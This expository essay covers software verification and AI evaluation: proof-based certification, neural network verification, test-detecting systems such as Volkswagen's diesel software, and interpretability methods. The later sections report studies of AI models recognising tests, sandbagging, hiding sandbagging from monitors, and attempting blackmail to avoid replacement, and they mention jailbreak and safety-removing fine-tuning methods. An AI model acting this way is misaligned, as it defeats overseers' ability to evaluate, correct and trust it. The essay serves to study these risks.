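Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can run flight-control software for long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (2011), sets objectives for how developers write and check the software, and does not require such a demonstration. The objectives become stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse.

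Developers must write tests from the requirements rather than the code. They then measure how much of the code those tests run. If the tests miss some code, developers have to find out why. A test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose and need removing.

At the strictest level, which applies if a failure could be catastrophic, running every line is not enough. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a heater should come on if the room is cold and the timer is on, or if there is a frost alarm. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough:

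| Room cold | Timer on | Frost alarm | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | On |
| No | Yes | No | Off |
| Yes | No | No | Off |
| Yes | No | Yes | On |

The first two tests differ only in the temperature, the first and third only in the timer, and the last two only in the alarm. A decision with ten separate conditions needs at least 11 such tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

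Coverage of this kind can reveal code that nobody asked for, but not code that is missing. It also depends little on which values the tests used. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to the standard tests for GCC, a widely used compiler, the share of lines run rose only from 75.1% to 75.6%. Yet random programs were finding many faults that the standard tests had missed.

DO-333, a supplement to the standard, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. They must justify the method and every assumption. If the proof is about the source code, they must also show that it holds for the compiled program, because compilers can introduce errors, as Yang and colleagues found. Some tests on the aircraft's actual computer are still necessary, because a proof about code does not show that the hardware behaves as expected. Airbus has used proofs in place of tests of individual functions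 for parts of the A380's software.

### Proofs written by AI

The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the amount of work it takes. The operating system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its developers spent about 20 person-years on the proof and the tools for it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is still rare because proofs have to be written by hand.

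Language models suit this task because a proof checker is a nearly perfect oracle. It checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and a model can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof.

Language models' early results in proving theorems were modest. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about a verified file system. In older work with GPT-4, the best result was 50% of 300 theorems with short proofs. Cobblestone, a newer specialised system, proved 48% of a 100-theorem benchmark.

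By 2026, researchers were giving models larger tasks. The compiler report describes using AI to write a machine-checked proof for one stage of a compiler, and cites another project that produced 10,000 lines of code and proof with the help of language models. *Harnessing Code Agents* gives Claude Code, a general programming assistant with no special training in proofs, a complete theorem to prove. The paper focuses on programs in which several processes share memory. These are much harder to verify, and earlier benchmarks mostly left them out.

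Recent results in mathematics show how quickly formal verification can now be done. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof in 24 days. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that its agents had taken 11 days to do the same for Fermat's Last Theorem.

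Mathematicians had agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says long before anyone proved it, but most programs have no precise specification. AI can reduce the work of proving a program correct, but someone still has to decide what to prove. If a model writes the specification too, it may write one that is easy to satisfy, and the checker will still accept the proof. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining faults will probably lie in the specifications and assumptions, where most of the faults in Intel's and Fonseca's studies already were.

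### What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network is also a program, so in principle the same methods apply. It consists of many simple units called neurons. A common kind adds up its inputs, then returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)  
h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂, and the property to prove is that y is never negative. A quick method is to calculate the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x.

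The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron gives 0, so y = x. If x is more than 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is not negative in either case, which proves the property.

Each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases a verifier must consider. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for preventing collisions between drones. Each network had 300 neurons, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their program avoided checking most of them individually by ruling out many at once. It proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. But Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every instance of it quickly as networks grow.

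Newer verifiers combine better estimates of the ranges with splitting, and run on graphics processors. They can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They typically check that changing each pixel of a particular picture by a tiny amount will not change the classifier's answer. A proof of this covers a huge number of altered pictures, but only those close to the original, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph from another angle.

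A proof about a neural network can also fail to hold when the network runs, because some verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their results at every step. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker could use these rounding errors to find altered pictures that fooled a network despite a proof that none existed.

Large language models are harder to verify than those image classifiers, partly because they have thousands of times as many parameters. It is also harder to define what to prove about them. Engineers can define when two pictures are nearly the same, but nobody has written a comparable definition of a harmful answer that covers every possible conversation, and a faster verifier would not supply one. Researchers might still prove narrower properties, perhaps with the help of work on understanding a model's internals.

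### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs to the effects that an AI system has on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that such a system should have a safety guarantee based on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which says what must not happen;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

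Suppose an AI system controls the heating in an empty house. The specification might require the pipes to stay above 2 °C. The world model would describe how fast the heater warms the house and how fast the house can lose heat. If the heater is strong enough, a verifier could prove that the pipes will stay above 2 °C in any weather the model covers. But if a storm breaks a window and the house loses heat faster than the model allows, the guarantee no longer applies.

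The proposal does not require a complete model of the world. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, and it can be deliberately pessimistic, for example by assuming the house loses heat faster than it does. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

Critics doubt that anyone can write the first two components for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof guarantees facts about a model, not about the world. Physics gives good models of a house, but nobody can predict in detail how a new DNA sequence would affect the human body, or how millions of people would react to an AI system's advice. A pessimistic model might have to treat almost every action as possibly harmful, so the verifier would approve nothing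 useful.

One reply is that AI could learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes systems that learn a model from experience, in a form that a verifier can analyse, and measure how far it differs from what they observe. It cites research in which parts of this already work. However, these measurements are samples, so a proof that relies on them still has the problem it was supposed to solve. The model's error could be much larger in a situation the system has never encountered.

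The C compiler CompCert and Intel's processors show that proofs can remove whole classes of faults that tests miss. But their developers had descriptions of the C language and of each processor operation to work from, and even those descriptions contained mistakes. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have no equivalent description of what it should do.

Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around an AI model. Suppose a neural network chooses a thermostat's target, and a short program then raises anything below 5 °C to 5 °C and lowers anything above 30 °C to 30 °C. An engineer can prove that the final target is always between 5 °C and 30 °C by checking three cases (below, above and within that range), without knowing anything about the network. The network could still heat an empty house to 30 °C all winter.

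## Systems that behave differently when tested

Estimates based on tests depend on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A system that can detect when it is being tested can pass every test and still fail constantly in use.

Suppose a thermostat's maker knows that a certification laboratory always cools its test chamber by exactly one degree a minute. The maker programs the controller to turn the heater on at the right temperature when it detects that rate of cooling. Otherwise, to save energy, the controller leaves the heater off until the room is 5 degrees too cold. Real rooms hardly ever cool at exactly one degree a minute, so the heater would usually come on late in them, but it would come on correctly in every laboratory test, however many the laboratory ran.

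### Why more of the same tests don't help

Testers can find a rare trigger by running enough tests. But when a fault is triggered by the absence of a test, the trigger's probability in each test (ε in the earlier formula) is 0, so no number of tests will reveal the fault.

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the thermostat is sound, a 9% chance that it has an ordinary fault that makes it fail 1% of tests, and a 1% chance that it recognises tests. After 1,000 passes, the chance of the ordinary fault has dropped to about 0.0004%. The chance that the thermostat recognises tests has risen slightly, to 1.1%, because such a thermostat always passes. Another million passes would leave it at 1.1%.

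Running more tests helps a little when a model recognises only some of them. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 1% of real uses and never when it recognises a test, but it fails to recognise one test in five. It will then misbehave in 0.2% of tests. Evaluators would need about 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, instead of the 300 they would need if it never recognised a test. A million tests would give them a very precise estimate of 0.2%, which is a fifth of the true rate, because more tests reduce the random error but not the bias.

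### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006, Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants, were about to take effect. According to a statement of facts that the company agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, so engineers working under them designed software to detect the official test.

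Regulators tested cars in a laboratory on rollers, called a dynamometer, at speeds set by published schedules. The software recognised these schedules and ran the emission controls fully during a test, so the car met the limit. On the road, it cut the controls back, and NOx emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit. Outside tests, larger models also used less of a fluid that removes NOx, so they could have a smaller fluid tank and more luggage space.

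In 2012, parts of some cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software to start in road mode and switch only when it detected a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen later added this check to cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

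The cars had been on sale for about five years when *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported exhaust measurements from three diesel cars, taken with portable equipment as they drove on public roads. California's regulator also tested two of the three in its laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the official laboratory test | NOx on five types of road route |
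|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 50% below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | 64% below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Not tested | Around or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

The report did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

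Thompson and colleagues could rule out some simple explanations. In the laboratory, the portable equipment's NOx readings differed from the laboratory's own by less than 20%. None of the cars had recorded a fault. The engines were already warm at the start of each road test, which normally lowers emissions. The researchers could not tell why the cars behaved differently, but suggested technical reasons such as an undersized catalyst. Vehicle B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway at a steady speed, so a road test with only that kind of driving would have missed the problem.

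Finding the cause took more than a year. Regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions, and its employees gave false explanations. According to the hearing record *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016), the company recalled nearly half a million cars in December 2014, supposedly to fix the emissions. California tested the repaired cars and found they still broke the limit. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained why. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later.

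Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) web page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars were involved and that they emitted up to 40 times the pollution the standard allowed. In September 2015, the EPA announced that it would begin screening cars for such software.

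Road tests of three cars revealed what years of official tests had missed, because the signs that the software used to recognise a test were absent on the road. The results could be compared because NOx can be measured in the same way on the road and in the laboratory. Evaluating AI models is harder, since evaluators often cannot see what a model does for its users, and harmful answers are harder to measure than NOx.

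### Recognising, reacting and deceiving

A system recognises a test if it has information that distinguishes the test from ordinary use. It reacts to the test if that information changes its behaviour. It deceives the testers if the purpose of the change is to give them a false impression.

Recognising a test does not imply behaving differently in it, and behaving differently does not imply an intent to deceive. A student may know they are taking an exam and answer the questions as usual. A nervous driver may drive worse with an examiner in the car, without wanting to mislead anyone. Volkswagen's software recognised the test and reacted to it, but its designers were responsible for the deception.

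A system can also behave differently in tests without recognising that it is being tested. A thermostat that averages its readings over ten minutes might work well in a steady test chamber but badly in a draughty hall. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this fragility and points out that during the test it can look exactly like a deliberate change of behaviour.

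Showing that a model recognises tests, reacts to them or deceives its testers takes different evidence in each case. To measure whether it recognises tests, researchers can ask it to sort them from real conversations. To show that it reacts to them, they have to change how strongly it suspects a test while keeping the task the same. Deception is the hardest to establish because they also need evidence of why the behaviour changed.

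### How well AI models recognise tests

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats. Newer models may well score higher.

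Asking a model about tests may make it suspicious, so researchers also look at what models write unprompted. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the safety report for that model, says that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it could do so without mentioning it.

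By early 2026, such remarks were making some tests hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no serious misbehaviour in early tests of the model. But the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

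### Does recognition change behaviour?

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This difference doesn't prove that suspicion of a test reduced the blackmail. The model may have been more likely to call the situation a test in runs where it was already less likely to attempt blackmail.

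In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of being tested, it took fewer covert actions the more aware it was. Part of the improvement may therefore be a reaction to the tests, but the researchers could not say how much.

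Anthropic tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested by weakening patterns of internal activity associated with that awareness. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though generally no more than Anthropic's earlier models. So awareness of being tested accounted for some of its good behaviour, but probably not for all of its improvement over those models. The method depends on finding the right patterns, and weakening them may have other effects on the model.

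### Evidence of deception

A model that has seen many examples of safety tests in training might give the expected answer just because the situation looks familiar, so these experiments do not show that the models were trying to mislead anyone.

Better evidence comes from experiments on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reviews several. In one, Li and colleagues (2025) told models to sandbag while a second model, the monitor, checked their reasoning and answers. When the models did not know about the monitor, it approved 2% to 6% of their successful sandbagging attempts. When they knew about it and were told to hide what they were doing, it approved 16% to 36%. The models could sometimes deceive a monitor when told to, but they usually failed.

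There is less evidence of models doing this without instructions. In a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues, two Claude models appear to have sandbagged although nobody had given them a goal that required it. Tice and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which Mistral Large was told to do its best, then found a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. It underperformed, but they did not establish why.

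There is strong evidence that models recognise many tests and good evidence that some behave differently in response. Evidence that models deceive testers on their own initiative is limited to a few artificial situations.

### Identical behaviour with different aims

Santos-Grueiro asks what evaluators could conclude even from flawless behaviour in tests. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

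- Evaluators see the model's behaviour in only a limited set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on information about whether it is in a test.
- Two different underlying aims would produce identical behaviour in those interactions but different behaviour elsewhere.

Therefore, no behavioural test of this kind can show which aim the model has, because the results would look the same either way, as with Srivastava's safe and unsafe models.

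The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two models behave identically in every test, testing can't distinguish them. The same is true of two ordinary calculators that differ only on a multiplication nobody has tried. The problem is worse when a model can recognise tests. Testers could expose a difference between the calculators by trying enough random inputs from real use, but this would not work with a model that could still tell that the inputs came from a tester.

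The theorem also does not show how likely such a pair of aims is. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that a model that behaves well is probably deceptive, or that tests are useless. Evaluators do not always need to identify a model's aims. To decide whether a model is safe enough for some use, they need to know how often it will cause harm in that use.

Santos-Grueiro gives a more practical result about how much behaviour can change between tests and use. Let I be the number of bits of information that the model's input carries about whether it is in a test, if tests and use are equally likely. Let V be the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in use. Then

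V ≤ √(2I)

If a system can use the input to guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested, the input carries about 0.007 bits of information, and the rate of misbehaviour can differ by at most 12 percentage points. If the input reveals the answer completely, I is 1 and the formula allows any difference. Making tests more realistic therefore helps, but even a small clue can allow a dangerous difference. I is also hard to establish, because even if today's models cannot recognise a test, a better one might find clues in the same input.

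In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two programs that had to cross a grid without falling into lava. Every test layout had guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use did. One program always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut if there were few guardrails. The table gives their failure rates in 100,000 runs each.

| Program | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
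| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

A few dozen runs without guardrails would have told the programs apart, but more runs with guardrails would not have. As with Volkswagen, the solution was to change the test conditions. This is easy once testers know what the program responds to, but with a language model they may not know.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one response when its instructions said it was in an evaluation and another when they said it was in use. It did this perfectly on new questions. But when the instructions were reworded, it gave the intended response in only 15.9% of cases and neither response in two-thirds. The model had learned to react to particular sentences, not to evaluations in general. The experiment shows that a model can switch in this way, but this one had been trained to do so, and varying the wording was enough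 to reveal that something was wrong.

### Abilities that a model can hide

Mahran argues that a test can prove that a model is able to distinguish two things but can't prove that it is unable to, because a failure may be deliberate. Similarly, a person who can tell red from green can pretend to be colour-blind, but a colour-blind person can't reliably pretend to see the difference.

Mahran describes each system by its partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups. The system cannot tell inputs in the same group apart, so it has to treat them the same way. The evaluator, whether a person or another model, also has a partition.

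In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning can be valid or flawed and the answer can be any digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 kinds of solution. The judge looks only at the answer, so it can distinguish only ten groups. It shows each solution to a model and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the original. Mahran calls this an echo test.

Suppose one model misreads 8 as 3. It has to give the same reply to an 8 as to a 3, so it gets at least one of them wrong. A second model reads only the answers, and reads them correctly. A third also notices whether the reasoning is valid but replies as if it hadn't. The second and third models pass every time, so the judge cannot tell them apart.

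Mahran proves that a model can pass the whole echo test only if it draws every distinction that the evaluator draws. No other test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which distinctions the model can draw. A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least the evaluator's distinctions, but not whether it can draw others. The evaluator can conclude from a failure that the model lacks one of these distinctions only if the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can.

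An evaluator who treats failures as a sign of sandbagging would, under exhaustive testing, wrongly accuse every model that is really weaker than the evaluator and miss any model that perfectly imitates the evaluator's own level. If a strong model imitates a weak one exactly, no evaluator can detect this from behaviour alone.

These results depend on idealised conditions, most importantly that the imitation is exact. A model would have to know how the weaker model responds to every input, including where it makes mistakes, and Mahran does not show that any real model could do this. Evaluators may be able to detect an inexact imitation, but only if they know how an honest weak model behaves.

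To be sure of finding a missing distinction, evaluators would have to try every input. A model that can't tell two inputs apart may also guess right on both, with a probability of up to 1 in 4. Trying each input five times reduces the chance of ten right guesses to less than 1 in 1,000. Even then, a pass shows only that the model can tell inputs apart, not that it can do anything useful with them, since a program that just copies its input would also pass the echo test.

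Mahran's theorem applies to a model that doesn't change, so evaluators can get around it by altering the model. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate weaker ones unless the input contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability. Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' internal numbers. This normally makes a model worse, but it significantly raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and test. Such a rise is good evidence of a hidden ability. If the score doesn't rise, the model may really lack the ability, or the change may not have released it.

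### Training that improves the score more than the system

A test can also become misleading when the system does not detect that it is being tested. Suppose the original thermostat, whose sensor reads 5 degrees too high below 10 °C, fails a test at 6 °C, and an engineer corrects only the table's entry for 6 °C. The thermostat now passes that test, but at 7 °C its sensor still reads 12 °C.

The same can happen when developers train an AI model on examples that resemble a test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. One test put the models in fictional ethical dilemmas, and training on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test but not their results in separate audits.

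Other training had wider effects. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing such a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

Nobody could have told from the original test scores alone how far the improvement extended. The separate audits also tested behaviour, but in situations unlike the training examples. Developers can lose this advantage if they keep using the same audits to choose between training methods. If they try 20 methods and keep the one with the best audit result, some of that result is probably luck, and they need new tests to find out how much.

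## Examining the parts of an AI system

Evaluators who can't rely on a model's behaviour in tests can examine the system's parts. Some parts, such as filters and search tools, are ordinary software that engineers can test separately. The model itself is a neural network whose parts formed during training, and nobody wrote a specification for them.

### Which layer refused?

A chatbot usually has other parts besides a model. A filter may reject a request before it reaches the model, and a second filter may block the answer. A router may choose which of several models replies. The system may also look up documents and add them to the request, or let the model use tools such as a web search.

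Suppose a student asks a chatbot a harmless chemistry question and gets the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that." The input filter may have reacted to one word, the model may have refused, or the output filter may have blocked a good answer. The reply is the same in each case, but retraining the model won't help if a filter was responsible. Even experts can blame the wrong part, as they apparently did for most of the Magentic-One runs that a content filter crashed.

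Refusals of harmful requests can be just as ambiguous. Suppose two chatbots each answer one harmful request in 1,000. Chatbot A's filter blocks 80% of them, and its model refuses 99.5% of the requests that get through. Chatbot B's filter blocks 99.9%, and its model never refuses.

| Harmful requests answered | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole product | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model with the filter switched off | 0.5% | 100% |

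A whole-system test with these requests gives the same result for both chatbots, however long it runs. But if someone finds a wording that the filters don't recognise, chatbot A will answer one harmful request in 200 and chatbot B will answer all of them. The filter hides the fault in chatbot B's model, just as a working sensor hides a failed one.

A tester who could switch off the filter would find this out with a handful of requests. The whole product still needs its own test, because the 0.1% for chatbot A is based on the assumption that requests which get past the filter are no harder for the model to refuse. That assumption may be wrong, since an unusual wording might get a request past both the filter and the model.

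*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a hiring system with several stages. The system assigns each applicant a job category, then a score between 0 and 1, and recommends those who score above a threshold. A wrong category, a wrong score or a badly chosen threshold could each cause the system to pass over a good applicant.

Cen and Alur call the plan of an AI system its skeleton. It shows the components and how they connect, but not the numbers the model learned. When X, formerly Twitter, published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders could see that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user followed, but they could not work out from the skeleton alone which posts a given user would see.

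### Levels of access

An outside auditor can test the layers separately only if the developer allows it. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see the outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as how probable the model considers each possible next word |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model's internals, but without being able to copy the model |
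| White-box | See and change everything inside the model, and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | See how the company built and uses the system, including its code, training data and own test results |

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors can't examine a system rigorously if they can only query it and observe its outputs, since they may not know that it has a filter. Its evidence comes from earlier research, not from a new experiment.

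White-box access helps an auditor find attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and keep making the changes that bring the system closer to failure. This works best for images, because pixels can be changed slightly, unlike words. Even so, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by doing these calculations on openly available models and then trying the resulting attacks on the closed ones. The resulting text often looks like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of it.

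Other researchers trained language models on a small number of harmful examples, which almost entirely undid their safety measures. The models had previously refused harmful requests but had kept the ability to answer them. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets also found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that others had overlooked and that tests of outputs could easily miss.

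Casper and colleagues add that black-box tests do little to help developers fix faults. A developer who knows only which inputs fail can train the model on those inputs, but this may leave the cause in place, as happened when the engineer corrected a single entry in the thermostat's table.

This evidence shows that auditors with more access can find more failures. How much they can conclude from finding none depends on their method.

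Developers worry that auditors with full access might leak a model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, or send their tests to run on the developer's computers.

In January 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors still relied mainly on black-box access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a change from this: in November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these outside organisations can use unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will study the models' internals. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information,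 but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

### What counts as a part of a network

An auditor with full access to a model's internals sees a huge collection of numbers. For each word it processes, a large language model calculates thousands of values, called activations, at each of its many layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes such models as "grown, not built", because developers choose how a model learns but not how it works afterwards.

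Neurons are the obvious parts to examine. Many researchers gave up on them because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, but this view is now disputed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls this a real advance but an overstated one, partly because the figure isn't directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

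Researchers could describe every neuron in a network and still have no specification to test them against. In the chain of eight parts, the tester knew that the number after the fourth part should be 14, so a 15 proved that something was wrong. Nobody knows what value a given neuron should have when a model answers honestly, so researchers can't pass or fail the parts of a network one by one. Instead, they look for particular information in the activations, or change the activations and see what happens to the output.

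### Probes

To build a probe for deception, researchers collect examples of honest and deceptive answers. They run the model on each example and record its activations at one layer. Then they look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and the researchers' program chooses the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (1, 0) and (3, 1) for two honest answers and (1, 3) and (2, 5) for two deceptive ones. If the score is a₂ − a₁, the honest answers score −1 and −2 and the deceptive ones score 2 and 3. The probe can then classify any new answer that scores above 0 as deceptive.

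A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about deception. The deceptive examples might have contained more negative sentences, for instance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training a harmless model to overuse double negatives was enough to set off their deception probes.

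False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million answers, the probe will flag about 90 deceptive ones and 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

Casper and colleagues explain how a negative result could be valuable. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Sample conversations can only show that it didn't in those cases. If no classifier could tell a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence, because the model can't react to a difference that it doesn't represent.

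But an auditor can try only some classifiers, so, as with Mahran's tests, not finding a distinction doesn't prove that it is absent. If a probe fails, the information may still be in another layer, or in a pattern more complicated than a weighted sum.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe only for something they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without choosing them in advance. It is a separate network that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training keeps two quantities small at once:

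Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The first sum measures how far the rebuilt activations, â, are from the originals. The second adds up the features, f, and λ sets its weight. Minimising this second sum pushes most of the features to zero. People or another model then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Suppose there are two activations and three features. One unit of the "law" feature adds (1, 0) to the activations, one unit of "French" adds (0, 1), and one unit of "French law" adds (0.7, 0.7). A French contract produces the activations (1.4, 1.4). The autoencoder could rebuild them from 1.4 units of "law" and 1.4 of "French", a total of 2.8 units, or from 2 units of "French law". Training favours "French law" because its total is lower.

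As a result, the "law" feature is zero for a text that is plainly about law, and an auditor watching only that feature would miss the contract. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this failure among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

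A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into text and another copy to turn the text back into the activation. If the second copy can reconstruct the activation, the text must have carried much of the activation's information.

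Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, because the tool's training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt accurately, even if they aren't true. Something missing from a description may also still be present in the activation.

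### Changing the activations

Probes and autoencoders show what information a model's activations contain. To find out how that information affects the output, researchers change some activations, keep the input the same, and compare the new output with the original.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce.

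Nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether the model was withholding the right answer or had become confused. The researchers found that features related to harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. To test this, they weakened one refusal feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. The model must therefore still have had most of the information it needed. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary, and the 7% of questions the model still got wrong need another explanation.

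If accuracy had stayed at 48%, the feature might have had nothing to do with the wrong answers. But the change might also have been too small to affect accuracy, or another part of the network might have taken over, since redundancy can hide what a part does as well as hide failures.

Interventions can also have side effects. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried to make models more honest by adding a fixed pattern to their activations. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

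### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, as Greenblatt and colleagues did to restore hidden abilities. A large rise in the score after training on a few good examples suggests that the model already had the ability, but the lack of a rise doesn't show that the ability is absent.

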